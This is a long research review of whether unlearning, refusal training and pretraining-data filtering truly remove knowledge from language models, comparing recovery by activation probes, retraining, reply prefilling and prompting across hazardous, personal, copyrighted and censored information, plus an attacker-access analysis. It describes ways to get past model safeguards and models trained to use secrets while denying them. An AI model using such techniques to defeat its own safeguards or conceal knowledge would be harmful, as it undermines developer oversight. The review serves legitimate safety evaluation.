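PARS resists retraining better than the other methods, but by less than the paper's text claims. Its word-for-word recall after retraining is 26.8, which is 35% lower than SAM's 41.3, rather than the 61% reported in the text. For questions, the drop from 50.1 to 45.3 is 9.6%, rather than the reported 19%.

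The claims about TOFU differ even more from the table. According to the text, PARS achieves perfect forgetting, as measured by how often a reply entails the true answer, but in the table this score is 13.0, down from 26.7 in the original model. PARS also cuts leakage over 64 sampled replies by 82.7%, according to the text, but in the table leakage falls from 84.3 to 73.7, a cut of about 13%. After retraining on TOFU, PARS and plain NPO both score 20.4.

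The table also suggests that these models still gave some of the answers. Every unlearned model scores at least 38.7 on the questions it was supposed to forget, compared with 63.7 before unlearning. NPO lowers this score by 35%, but it also causes a 24% drop on questions the model should still answer, so much of the apparent forgetting could be general damage.

Some of the scores after retraining also reflect new learning. The models unlearned with GradDiff and SimNPO score 73.2 and 78.9 on word-for-word recall, well above the original model's 56.3. Recovery alone couldn't raise them above the original, so retraining must have taught them some of the text afresh. The retraining material came from the same forget set as the test, so we can't tell how much of the rest is recovery.

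### Telling ignorance from suppression

In *The Geometry of Ignorance*, Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026) look for signs of ignorance in the activations without training a probe. They take a question about Harry Potter, replace the real names with invented ones, and subtract the altered question's activations from the original's. They expect the difference to reflect what the model associates with the real names. Across many questions, these differences should point in similar directions if the model knows the subject and scatter if it doesn't.

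They tried this on ten chat models, using 96 questions about Harry Potter and 100 about TOFU's invented authors, whom none of the models could have heard of. They divided each set into ten batches, found the average direction for each batch and measured the squared distances between these directions, where 0 means identical and 2 means perpendicular. In all ten models, the average distance was smaller for Harry Potter than for TOFU. The gap was wide in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 (0.42 for Harry Potter against 1.27 for TOFU) and very small in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 (1.12 against 1.15).

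The two sets differ in more than the models' knowledge of them. The Harry Potter questions share one cast, so the same swap, "Alex Ryden" for "Harry Potter", recurs and would produce similar differences even in a model that had never been trained on either name. The TOFU questions concern many different authors, so the names change from one question to the next and the differences would scatter anyway. Adding Star Wars as a second familiar subject, as Peleg and colleagues do, doesn't help, because it also has a recurring cast. A hundred questions about a single invented author would be a fairer test.

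The strength of the effect is also unclear. The main table gives an effect size of 21.5 for the measure that best separates the two sets, but appendix tables give 0.49 and 0.92 for the same measure. Choosing the layer with the greatest separation for each measure may explain part of the discrepancy.

It matters more to auditors whether they can use scatter to tell how thoroughly a model has unlearned something. Peleg and colleagues applied five unlearning methods to three models and three subjects, then tried to recover the knowledge in four ways. Scatter significantly and stably predicted recovery by only one of these, showing the model a few example questions with their answers (a correlation of −0.51). But there was hardly any recovery to predict, because the examples never changed an unlearned model's accuracy by more than 12 points, or 3 questions out of 25.

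Some of these runs may not have unlearned anything. The paper prints the exponent in NPO's loss as $-\beta$ instead of $\beta$, which would reward a model for making the unwanted text more likely. This could be a misprint. But in all 12 runs on Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, the two versions of NPO increased the overlap between the models' replies and the answers they were meant to forget, as one would expect if the code had the same error.

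Gradient ascent silenced the models, with an overlap of zero every time, but its effect on scatter was inconsistent. For Star Wars in Llama 3, the distance rose from 0.53 to 0.80, toward ignorance. For Harry Potter in Qwen2.5, it fell from 0.53 to 0.28, which would suggest that unlearning had improved the model's knowledge of the books. I would not expect a measure of ignorance to behave like that, so the method can't yet be used to certify that a model has forgotten something.

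### Relearning as a test without probes

Relearning tests avoid the question of how much a probe contributes, because they measure only what the model itself can do after a little retraining. Suppose that, in the earlier Texas example, one refusal score applied to many questions, while each answer had its own number. Retraining on a few of the questions would lower the score for all of them, and the model would answer the rest again too. If unlearning had erased those other answers, the model could only guess at them.

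Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, built their test around this difference. They retrained unlearned models on some of the removed facts and tested them on others that nobody could guess from the first group. The MUSE retraining test lacks this separation. For facts from pretraining, the models regained 88% of the accuracy they had before unlearning.

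They also found signs that unlearning looks more robust when the facts come from a short extra round of training than when they come from pretraining. TOFU and MUSE both add their material in an extra round, so good results on them, including those for PARS, may not carry over to knowledge that a model absorbed from thousands of documents.

Retraining on unrelated text gives even clearer evidence, because that text can't teach the model the missing facts. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) found that such retraining almost completely restored performance after RMU and another method, LLMU. Some of the knowledge was accessible without retraining. Rephrasing a question, or putting five examples before it, could raise accuracy on unlearning benchmarks more than tenfold.

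*BLUR* (2025) reports a similar pattern for gradient ascent, NPO and a third method, SCRUB. Retraining on each data set raised the scores, even when the text had little to do with the forgotten subject. Closely related text raised them more, and even "Lorem ipsum", a meaningless filler text, raised them slightly. The scores measure how much a model's answers overlap with those it gave before unlearning, so part of the rise may only mean that a damaged model had gone back to writing normal sentences.

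### Leaving the knowledge out

Developers can avoid having to remove knowledge from a model by filtering it out of the pretraining data. In *Deep Ignorance*, the most thorough public test of filtering, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on filtered text and one on the unfiltered text. The models have the same architecture and amount of training and differ mainly in their data, which makes the comparison much cleaner than in most unlearning studies.

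The filter has two stages. The first looks for terms from a list that a language model compiled from 24,453 scientific documents related to WMDP's biology questions. About 92% of the pretraining documents contained too few of these terms to need the second stage. In that stage, a small classifier selects which of the remaining documents to remove, so that an ordinary biology textbook can be kept even if it contains many of the terms. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

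The strong version of the filter skips the classifier and removes every document the list flags, which was 8.4% of the pretraining documents and 9.4% of those in a shorter final phase. The weak version uses the classifier in the final phase only, where it removes about 5% of the documents.

WMDP is easy to game, since always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of its biology questions right. O'Brien and colleagues so dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a second version of the test in which the model isn't shown the options and is scored on the probability it assigns to each answer. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version.

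The researchers found no loss of general ability from filtering, as measured by tests of common sense, reading and academic subjects outside biology. But filtering removed one document in twelve, and these tests may not detect everything the models failed to learn as a result. The models were also too weak to show how filtering would affect the abilities of frontier models. They were trained on 550 billion tokens, and the researchers stopped training once the unfiltered model scored above 50% on the original WMDP biology questions.

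### How long does the ignorance last?

O'Brien and colleagues also tested whether the filtered models could withstand retraining. For comparison, they applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model. Like RMU, this method targets activations. It trains a finished model further so that its activations for harmful text become perpendicular to the original ones. Before the retraining test, filtering and circuit breaking did about equally well.

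Retraining on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid the effect of circuit breaking but didn't change the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology. Text unrelated to biological threats can restore suppressed knowledge, but it can't supply knowledge that a model never had. This is probably the best evidence in the field that suppressed knowledge is different from absent knowledge, and it doesn't depend on a probe.

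Retraining on the hazardous subject itself is a harder test because it supplies the missing knowledge. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of it, more than ten times what the best earlier safeguards had withstood. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't a very large amount. It is about 0.06% of the models' training text, and the retraining took around 17 hours on two graphics processors. They think finding good data would be the main obstacle, and point out that WMDP's questions and documents cost over \$200,000 to make.

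Later work suggests that one can increase the resistance. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) filters individual tokens instead of whole documents, because unwanted material often appears in otherwise harmless documents and removing them entirely wastes good data. The filtering has a larger effect on larger models. In the largest models tested, it set back learning of the filtered subject as much as a 7,000-fold cut in training computation would have. These models were still small, with at most 1.8 billion parameters.

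*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combines filtering with unlearning. The method pretrains a model on filtered text and repeatedly interrupts this training with gradient ascent on the unwanted subject. The experiments used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. To predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model, the resulting 1-billion-parameter model needed over 20 times as much retraining on such papers as a model trained with filtering alone.

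That result makes relearning tests harder to interpret. A model that has never seen medical text learns it faster than one trained against it, so relearning speed can't depend only on how much a model still knows. A model that has forgotten something should relearn it about as fast as one that never knew it. Much faster relearning suggests that the knowledge is still there, while much slower relearning suggests that training has made the material harder to learn.

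Comparison with an unfiltered model is just as necessary. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), retraining the genome model Evo 2 on viral genomes left out of its original data improves some of its hazardous capabilities. But nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have done had it trained on those genomes from the start, so it is hard to say how much protection the filtering gave.

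### When the prompt supplies the facts

A model trained on filtered data can still understand material it has not learned if that material is in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked the models each one with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. A model that can search the web could find such material itself, though the researchers note that a person could then search for it too.

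Circuit breaking did better here. Models trained with it often failed even when given the answer, because the method disrupts how a model processes the subject as well as what it can recall. Combining it with filtering gave the broadest protection of any defense tested. But no model resisted being retrained on the subject and then given the abstract.

Filtering also seems to work better on facts than on behaviour. Two other groups, Maini and colleagues and Li and colleagues, removed toxic and other harmful text from pretraining data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful replies, even after safety training. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the difference depends on how much a model needs to know. A precise scientific fact may appear in only a few documents, and a model that hasn't read them can't state it. But a model needs no special knowledge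 to be rude or to try to help with a harmful request, and one that has never seen such behaviour may be worse at recognising and avoiding it.

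## Does the finding extend to hazardous, private, copyrighted and censored knowledge?

Shrivastava and Holtzman decoded single numbers, such as a country's average IQ. Developers also want models to withhold dangerous technical knowledge, personal data, copyrighted text and, in China, politically sensitive facts. Extending the result to these is an argument by analogy, and it needs four conditions to hold:

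1. The model learned the material.
2. It computes the material while processing the text in front of it, even if it then refuses.
3. It represents the material compactly enough for a small decoder to read.
4. The decoder works on items that were not in its training data.

A country's average IQ meets these conditions fairly easily. Pretraining text mentions countries very often, a sentence about Norway is enough to bring up what a model associates with it, and the answer is one number. There are enough countries to fit a probe on some and test it on others. Other kinds of knowledge can fail any of the four conditions.

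### Hazardous facts and long procedures

Technical knowledge can vary greatly in size. To take a harmless example from baking, the oven temperature for a loaf is a single number, and a model that has learned it may well represent it much as it represents average IQ. A full recipe has many ordered steps, and a good baker must also judge whether the dough has risen enough and know what to do if it hasn't.

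Some evidence suggests that the finding extends to single hazardous facts. WMDP probes by Reisizadeh and colleagues recovered answers that models no longer gave after unlearning. However, the work lacked a control, so it is unclear how much of the answers came from the probes rather than the models.

Long procedures are harder to decode, partly because errors accumulate. If a decoder gets each of 20 steps right 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets the whole procedure right only 36% of the time.

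A more basic problem is that the model may never compute most of the procedure. It chooses each word based on the text so far. It may plan some of its answer in advance, but it probably settles the details of step 15 only after writing the first 14 steps, and a model that refuses never writes them. Judgement depends even more on context. Until someone says that the dough hasn't risen, nothing prompts the model to compute a remedy, so a probe can't read one. *Can Activation Oracles Bypass Safety Training?* describes an attempt to decode open-ended refused content, but could not fully distinguish decoding from the decoder answering by itself.

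### Did the model memorise the personal data?

In 2021, Carlini and colleagues extracted names, phone numbers and email addresses from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, using only its outputs (recounted in *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification*, 2026). Luo, Chen and colleagues later questioned how much of this kind of leakage comes from memory. In *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (2026), they re-examined it in 32 languages and found that models reconstruct far less personal data when the prompt contains few cues to the answer. For example, if a prompt shows that a company builds its email addresses from first and last names, a model can give the right address for an employee it has never come across. A probe that decoded that address would not reveal anything the model had stored.

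A model's failure to produce personal data is just as hard to interpret. *Sleeping Secrets* (2026) points out that low direct recovery doesn't show whether the data is gone or still intact inside the model. Audit results can also go out of date. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) observes that a model that doesn't memorise personal data when first trained on it may do so later in training.

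One advantage of memorised personal data for researchers is that nobody can infer one person's postcode from another's, so a decoder that finds the right postcode for a new person must have got it from the model. In *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026) used this to test unlearning. They invented 400 people and trained two open models to recite each person's year of birth, blood type, Canadian postcode and social insurance number. They then used five unlearning methods to try to make the models forget some of these details.

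One of the methods teaches the model to reply "I don't know", which makes it similar to refusal training. To recover the hidden information, Hu and colleagues took the possible answer that the model scored highest. For blood types, this raised accuracy from 15%, about what guessing would give, to 90%. For years of birth, the average error fell to 0.6 years, with any error above 20 years counted as 20. The method hid postcodes less well. The model's ordinary replies already got 53% of the characters right, compared with about 7% for random guessing, and the same approach raised this to 87%.

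Gradient ascent pushes the right answer so far down the ranking that it is often the least likely of all the candidates, so an auditor can find it by looking at the bottom. For one variant of the method, Hu and colleagues report recovering 97% of the characters in the "forgotten" postcodes this way, though the test covered only five people. The same search recovered no additional postcode characters from a model that had never seen the postcodes.

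NPO changes the model less as the answer becomes less likely, and it left much weaker traces. The postcodes the model ranked as most likely included closer matches than an equally long list of random ones, but Hu and colleagues could not reliably pick out the right one. They also stored the model's parameters at lower precision. This had partly restored other kinds of unlearned knowledge in earlier work by Zhang and colleagues, but by itself it recovered little here. A weakness that researchers find with one kind of knowledge may therefore not exist with another.

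Hu and colleagues worked with the models' final scores rather than their hidden layers. Reading these scores doesn't require a probe, but ordinary chat users don't see them. The models had also memorised every detail perfectly, which is unlikely for a phone number that appears once or twice in a real model's training data.

### Reading facts about people from a name

*Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua et al., 2025) tested whether a decoder can read memorised personal facts from a model's hidden layers. The decoder, called an activation oracle, is a generative probe trained on a wide variety of questions about activations, in the hope that it can answer new ones. The researchers trained models on biographies of 100 invented people, each with attributes such as a favourite food and sport. They then showed the models a sentence that gave a person's name but none of their attributes, and asked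 the oracle about that person.

The oracles got about 14% of the answers right with three open models, compared with about 5% for an untrained decoder. They got 35% right with Claude Haiku 3.5. The oracles had never trained on the biographies, so the correct answers must have come from the activations, apart from lucky guesses. In a similar test by Li and colleagues, earlier decoders did not do significantly better than chance.

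But the open models got over 80% of the answers right when asked directly. Either a name alone doesn't make a model compute most of what it has learned about a person, or the oracle can't read most of what the model computes. The models also didn't refuse to give these facts, so the experiment shows nothing about refusal.

A model can infer personal attributes, such as someone's likely income or religion, from their name, job or writing style. Unlike a memorised fact, an inferred attribute may not appear anywhere in the training data, so a developer may have no record to remove. A capable decoder could also make the same inference. These attributes are compact, usually a number or a category, but Shrivastava and Holtzman's probes did much worse on political leaders and invented people than on countries, so the evidence for individuals is weak.

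### Reciting a book and knowing what is in it

Copyright generally protects an author's wording, not the facts in a book. A model may know how a novel ends from reviews without being able to recite a sentence of it, and removing the novel from its training data would not remove that knowledge. Knowing a book's content is like knowing other facts, so the analogy with numbers a model refuses to give is fairly close. Verbatim recall is different because a recited passage is longer than a number.

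The MUSE probes of Reisizadeh and colleagues recovered a good deal of text from models that no longer recited it. But they recovered it one word at a time, as the model read the preceding text, not as a whole article from a single activation.

By contrast, a model that refuses to recite a book processes only the request and its own refusal. Neither contains the opening words of, say, page 40, so there is no reason to expect the model's activations to contain the rest of that page. The parameters may still store the page, and prompting the model with the opening words might make it produce the rest. A probe could perhaps read a famous first line from the activations during a refusal, but the MUSE result gives little reason to expect it to recover whole chapters.

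Output-level protection also has weaknesses. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* describes a filter, studied by Ippolito and colleagues (2022), that blocked all verbatim copying but still let memorised information through when a prompt slightly changed the style of the text.

### Secrets that researchers implant

Researchers can be fairly sure that a model knows a secret if they trained the secret into it themselves. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of model to use a secret while refusing to reveal it. One gives hints about a word, such as "gold", that it never states. Another follows an encoded instruction in its prompt. A third gives advice suited to users of one gender but denies knowing the user's gender. A small auditor language model then tried to guess the secret from a single exchange, with or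 without further evidence.

When the models answered ordinary requests, words decoded from their activations helped the auditor in most settings. The same kind of evidence from models without the secret generally didn't help, so the improvement came from the implanted knowledge.

The models refused when asked directly for the secret, and reading their activations helped less in this case. It still worked better than reading only the exchange for the encoded instruction and the user's gender. But the best techniques used the model's outputs, by writing the beginning of a reply, or of the user's next message, and having the model continue it. They succeeded more than 90% of the time in those two settings. No technique worked well on the secret word.

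Cywiński and colleagues think activations helped less because a model can refuse without using its secret. A model has to retrieve the word "gold" to give a hint about it, but not to say "I can't tell you", so in most refusals there may be nothing for a probe to find. Models do sometimes work out an answer they refuse to give. In Liu and colleagues' A/B experiment, they always worked out the letter they withheld. Researchers therefore have to check, for each model and each kind of question, whether the activations contain the refused answer.

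Implanted secrets can also be unusually easy to read. In an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues trained the word and gender models almost entirely on material related to the secret, and reading activations worked unrealistically well on the secret word. For the final version, they added ten times as much unrelated conversation. In pretraining, a model learns a fact alongside far more unrelated material than that.

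Karvonen and colleagues ran their oracles on the same kinds of model. On the secret word, the oracle was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used activations. On the encoded instruction, the scores were 59% against 52%. The oracles matched or beat the best output-based method on two of the three kinds of secret. But they often give wrong answers and aren't trained to express uncertainty. Training them on more relevant examples may not help. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) finds that an oracle trained on activations like these can develop blind spots for particular concepts, so its failure to report a secret is weak evidence that the secret is absent.

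### Facts that developers censor

Chinese developers train their models to censor political topics, which makes these models a more natural test case than models with an implanted secret. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) asked two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models 90 questions on subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests. They checked the replies against more than 1,500 facts collected from an uncensored OpenAI model.

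Over ten replies to each question, the smaller Qwen model gave 26% of the facts before it was trained to be honest about unrelated subjects and 73% afterwards. Since the training material didn't contain the censored facts, the model must have known most of them already. The same reasoning applies to O'Brien and colleagues' experiment, where retraining on Wikipedia undid circuit breaking. The researchers favoured questions that the models sometimes answered truthfully, so the percentages don't apply to every censored topic.

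Other techniques also worked better than simple questioning, including starting the model's reply for it, showing it earlier questions with truthful answers, and having it continue a text outside the usual chat format. The last two also worked on three much larger open models, including DeepSeek-R1. But having the model write the user's side of the conversation made the replies less honest, although it had worked well on two of the implanted secrets.

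All these techniques work through what the model writes. Casademunt and colleagues used activations mainly to detect falsehoods. In the smaller model, a linear probe did this nearly as well as asking the model to judge its own reply, but in the larger one it did worse. Detecting a false reply also doesn't reveal the true answer. The researchers also tried sparse autoencoders, which break activations into components that people can often interpret, but most of the components reflected words already in the text.

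Probes can also detect that a topic is sensitive. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Frank (2026) fitted linear probes to nine open models to separate politically sensitive questions from ordinary ones. When whole topics were held out, the probes were 94% to 100% accurate. They separated the questions perfectly when no topics were held out, but this is weak evidence because, with only 48 questions, probes also fitted randomly shuffled labels perfectly. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) likewise finds that China-sensitive topics stand out in the activations of Qwen2.5. These results concern only whether a model recognises a sensitive question, which it can do without knowing the answer.

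Frank also removed the direction associated with political sensitivity from the activations. According to the abstract, most models then gave accurate answers, but in the results table accurate replies rose only from 15 to 17 out of 32. After the edit, Qwen3-8B gave replies that put Pearl Harbor in place of Tiananmen, and only about 1 in 100 replies was accurate. Frank concludes that this model stores the facts and the censorship together, but the edit may simply have damaged the model.

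Comparing a model's answers in two languages is simpler and gives better evidence of hidden knowledge. One of Frank's models, GLM-Z1, answered all 32 sensitive questions in English but refused 3 of 16 in Chinese.

*Correcting Suppressed Log-Probabilities in Language Models with Post-Transformer Adapters* (Sanchez, 2026) comes closest to recovering censored facts from activations. It uses 31 items, each pairing a true statement with false alternatives, and a model passes an item if it assigns the true statement the highest probability. Sanchez used 15 items to train a small module that adjusts the last hidden state, then tested it on the other 16. Across several random splits, Qwen3 models of three sizes passed an average of 11% to 39% of the held-out items with the module and 6.5% without it.

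The baseline for this apparent success on unseen facts is doubtful. Elsewhere in the paper, the unmodified 8-billion-parameter model passes 14 of the 31 items (45%), more than with either version of the module (11% and 22.5%). The two baselines seem to come from different ways of calculating the probabilities, so the module may have been correcting a problem in the set-up rather than censorship.

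The module may have succeeded without using any knowledge of the facts. Sanchez wrote the false statements to match the official Chinese line, so the module could do better on new items just by learning to favour statements that contradict that line. A test in which some of the statements that contradict the official line were also false would show whether the module was using knowledge of the facts or only this pattern. The main experiments also used base models, which have had no refusal training.

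Sometimes a censored model writes the withheld material in its reasoning, where people can read it without a probe. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) compares DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning with its final answers on 99 heavily censored topics. For nearly all of them, the reasoning contains more keywords related to the prompt than the final answer does, though some of these keywords may only restate the question.

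None of these studies on censorship decodes a specific censored fact from a chat model's activations while the model refuses to state it. There is good evidence that censored models have learned many of the facts, but it comes from the models' outputs.

| Category | Unit of information | Evidence from activations | Evidence from outputs only | How well the analogy holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single hazardous facts | A number, name or short answer | Reisizadeh and colleagues recovered answers from unlearned models, without a control | Unrelated retraining undoes some suppression | Fairly well, if the model learned the fact |
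| Long hazardous procedures | Many ordered steps, plus judgement | Inconclusive | Unguarded models can write detailed answers | Poorly, because a refusing model may never compute most of the steps |
| Memorised personal facts | A number, date or short phrase | Karvonen and colleagues read 14% to 35% of invented people's attributes from models willing to state them | Hu and colleagues recovered "forgotten" details from final scores; Luo and colleagues attribute much apparent leakage to cues | Moderately, for facts the model has memorised well |
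| Inferred personal attributes | A number or category | Shrivastava and Holtzman had weak results for individuals | Jailbroken models give estimates, which may be erratic | Close in form, but with weak support |
| Copyrighted wording | Long exact passages | Reisizadeh and colleagues recovered news text word by word from unlearned models, without a control | Slight changes of style can get memorised text past a filter for exact copies | Poorly for long passages |
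| Knowledge of copyrighted content | Facts about a plot or an article | Reisizadeh and colleagues recovered some answers, which the model may have learned elsewhere | Unlearned models still answer some questions | Fairly well, but the knowledge may not come from the protected text |
| Implanted secrets | A word, an instruction or a user's gender | Cywiński and colleagues and Karvonen and colleagues recovered some secrets | Starting the reply succeeds over 90% of the time for two of three kinds | Well in form, but the training is artificial and a refusal may not use the secret |
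| Censored facts | A fact or short statement | Probes detect sensitive topics and false replies; Sanchez's test of the facts themselves has a doubtful baseline | Casademunt and colleagues raised the share of facts given from 26% to 73% in one model | Well for hidden knowledge, but unproven for decoding |

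## What could an attacker gain by reading activations?

To read a model's activations, an attacker has to run the model or get into the machines that run it. Most chatbot users can do neither, and most people with that access have easier ways to get at what the model knows. A probe could still give them some extra information, though less than a correlation of 0.8 or 0.9 suggests.

### Who has access?

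A customer of a hosted model sends and receives text. Buckmann and colleagues used only open models because, as far as they knew in 2025, no leading provider of proprietary models gave access to hidden states. Even a service that returned the probability of every token would show only the last layer's output. That would still be a leak, since Hu and colleagues recovered "forgotten" blood types from final scores, but an attacker could not read the earlier layers.

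Open-weight models have no such barrier, and the best of them are not far behind the best closed ones. In May 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that they had trailed by an average of four months since January on its Capabilities Index, an aggregate measure of model capability. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated a gap of three months and 7 points. These figures are rough, since the uncertainty range for a single open model, Kimi K2.6, runs from 148 to 159. The lag also varies by subject, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at 6 to 7 months for cyber capabilities as of October 2026.

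If a closed model has a dangerous skill, an open model may well have a similar one within a year. But the index measures general ability, so an open model could reach the same score without the knowledge in question if its developers had filtered their training data.

A closed model's developers can read its activations too. Some employees might have research tools that display activations but no permission to copy or retrain the model. Outside evaluators may also get to read activations, since Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, has backed giving them access to companies' internal systems.

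The attacker's remaining option is to steal the weights (the model's parameters). In May 2025, Anthropic described more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must authorise access to the weights and limits on how much data can leave the systems that hold them. Anthropic designed these controls mainly to stop sophisticated non-state attackers. The data limits protect the model as a whole but do little to protect a single fact, which takes almost no bandwidth to send.

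States are harder to defend against. In December 2026, the Financial Times reported that security assessments had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3 on a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND. The report relied on two unnamed sources, and Reuters could not verify it, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. According to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026), such a rating suggests the companies can withstand conventional cyberattacks but not espionage by technically advanced states. Anthropic responded that countering such states requires more investment, and OpenAI said that model security is one of its main priorities.

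Someone who stole a model's weights would avoid any safeguards that run as separate software, such as the classifiers Anthropic lists among its protections. Refusal training changes the weights themselves, so the thief would still need a way around it.

### Why not just retrain the model?

Someone who steals a model's weights is unlikely to try probing first, because they can retrain the model to write out its answers in full. Shrivastava and Holtzman cite studies in which minimal retraining, sometimes on innocuous data, made aligned models unsafe again. The censored Qwen model studied by Casademunt and colleagues gave most of the censored facts after honesty training on unrelated subjects. No probe has recovered anything comparable from a refusing model.

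In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, calls the safeguards on open-weight models "effectively meaningless". That is fair for safeguards that only suppress an answer, but too strong when the model never learned the answer, because there is no suppressed answer for light retraining to recover.

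The table compares the main routes. The entries for effort are rough judgements.

| Route | Access | Labelled data | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting past refusals with prompts | Chat | None | Low without a text filter, often high with one | Free text |
| Retraining | Weights | Sample replies, which need not contain the missing facts | Moderate | Free text on subjects the model knows, from an altered model |
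| Editing activations to prevent refusal | Weights | Examples of refused and answered requests | Low to moderate | Free text, sometimes damaged |
| Supervised probe | Activations | Known answers for similar items | Low | One number or category per item |
| Generative probe | Activations, usually with a decoder trained for that model | Questions and answers about other activations | High at first, then low | Short text, which may come from the decoder |

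Supervised probes have the narrowest output of the five and some of the strictest data requirements. They hardly change whether someone with the weights can get harmful instructions from a model.

### What a probe can add

A probe leaves the model unchanged. Retraining can add knowledge to a model or damage what was already there, so a retrained model's answers are imperfect evidence about the original. This advantage of probes matters a good deal to an auditor who wants to know what a particular model contains, but much less to an attacker who would take the answer from any version of the model.

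Attackers would care more about probes if they worked where other methods fail. Liu and colleagues found something like this in their two largest Qwen2.5 models. A probe could read the withheld letter, although editing the activations did not change the models' replies. But they did not try retraining those models, and the secret could only be one of two letters.

Buckmann and colleagues have broader evidence from models that weren't refusing. For most statistics about US counties, the written answers clustered on a few values, while the probe's estimates were spread out much like the real figures. Across two data sets, the probe's estimates had a rank correlation with the true values that was on average 0.16 higher than that of the written answers, for models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The probe still did better on most variables when they tested a reasoning model, which used a median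 of 1,767 tokens per answer, compared with 8 for the model it was based on.

The probe learned from official figures for some of the counties, whereas the models in those comparisons had to answer without that training. Someone with the weights could retrain the model on the same figures and ask it about the remaining counties, an obvious alternative that the comparisons leave out. If the retrained model did as well as the probe, the probe's advantage would come from training on those figures rather than from reading activations.

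The evidence is weaker still for refused information. Shrivastava and Holtzman dropped every item for which they failed to get past the refusal, because they had no answer to compare with the probe's prediction. The probe's accuracy on those items is therefore unknown, and measuring it would require an independent source for the answers.

A probe can also reveal attributes that nobody asked the model about, and here the evidence is better. Shrivastava and Holtzman's neutral sentence is one example. Buckmann and colleagues also found that activations from little more than an entity's name could improve standard methods for filling gaps in a table of statistics. On US counties, using the activations reduced the average error by 14%. Their probes were usually more accurate when the prompt named the attribute, but someone could record one set of activations without naming any and reuse it for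 each new attribute. They would never have to ask the model a suspicious question, so a company's software that monitors for such questions would miss them. Someone running an open-weight model on a private computer wouldn't face such monitoring at all.

### The label problem

All of this assumes that the attacker already knows some of the answers. For example, a baker who knows the right oven temperature for 50 kinds of bread could fit a probe to those and use it to estimate the temperature for 100 more. Without any known temperatures, the baker couldn't fit the probe, because the activations contain thousands of numbers and nothing marks which combination of them represents temperature or which values mean a hotter oven.

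An attacker who already knows some of the answers can use a supervised probe to learn the answers for new items of the same kind, but must get the first answers elsewhere. The probe is also of little use for a one-off secret, such as a single password, because there are no similar items with known answers to train it on.

An attacker doesn't need many labels. With 50 labelled examples, Buckmann and colleagues' probes beat the model's written answers on nearly all variables in their five data sets. They also tried to do without labels for the attribute they wanted, with mixed results. A decoder trained on other attributes, such as income and life expectancy, usually did worse than the written answers. Training on the same attribute in other parts of the world didn't work reliably either. The activations apparently don't encode different quantities in a common format that a decoder could learn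 once and reuse.

Adding the model's own written answers as rough labels for the missing attribute did work. The decoder then beat those written answers almost every time, by an average of 7.2 percentage points of rank correlation. It can do so because errors in individual answers partly cancel out when it fits a pattern to all of them. If a model refuses to state an attribute, though, someone would first have to circumvent the refusals to get those rough answers, as Shrivastava and Holtzman did.

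Published averages are another source of labels. Buckmann and colleagues trained probes on figures for the US states and used them to estimate figures for counties. On most variables, this was more accurate than asking the model, but with the Llama models, the population estimates were worse than random. Public figures for large groups could therefore help an attacker estimate a sensitive attribute for smaller ones, if the model represents both in the same way.

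### How much information is in each answer?

A correlation of 0.8 sounds impressive, but it corresponds to less information than the answer to one yes-or-no question. To see why, assume that the prediction and the true value (or the model's own answer, if that is the label) are jointly Gaussian, meaning that together they follow a two-dimensional bell curve. A Gaussian quantity with variance $\sigma^2$ has an entropy of $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(2\pi e\sigma^2)$ bits. Learning the prediction reduces the variance to $\sigma^2(1-r^2)$. The information gained is the difference between the two entropies:

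$$I = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(2\pi e\sigma^2) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\!\left(2\pi e\sigma^2(1-r^2)\right) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1-r^2)$$

Each bit of information halves the spread of plausible values. At $r = 0.8$, the gain is 0.74 bits, which leaves 60% of the original spread. If life expectancy varied between countries with a standard deviation of 7 years, the probe would reduce the uncertainty about one country to 4.2 years.

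Written instructions contain far more information. Claude Shannon's *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951) estimated that each letter carries between about 0.6 and 1.3 bits, based on people's guesses at the next letter of a text. At roughly one bit per character, a two-page procedure of 6,000 characters contains about 6,000 bits. The last column below gives the number of separate predictions that would carry as much information.

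| Correlation | Spread that remains | Bits per item | Items needed for 6,000 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 80% | 0.32 | about 18,600 |
| 0.7 | 71% | 0.49 | about 12,400 |
| 0.8 | 60% | 0.74 | about 8,100 |
| 0.9 | 44% | 1.20 | about 5,000 |

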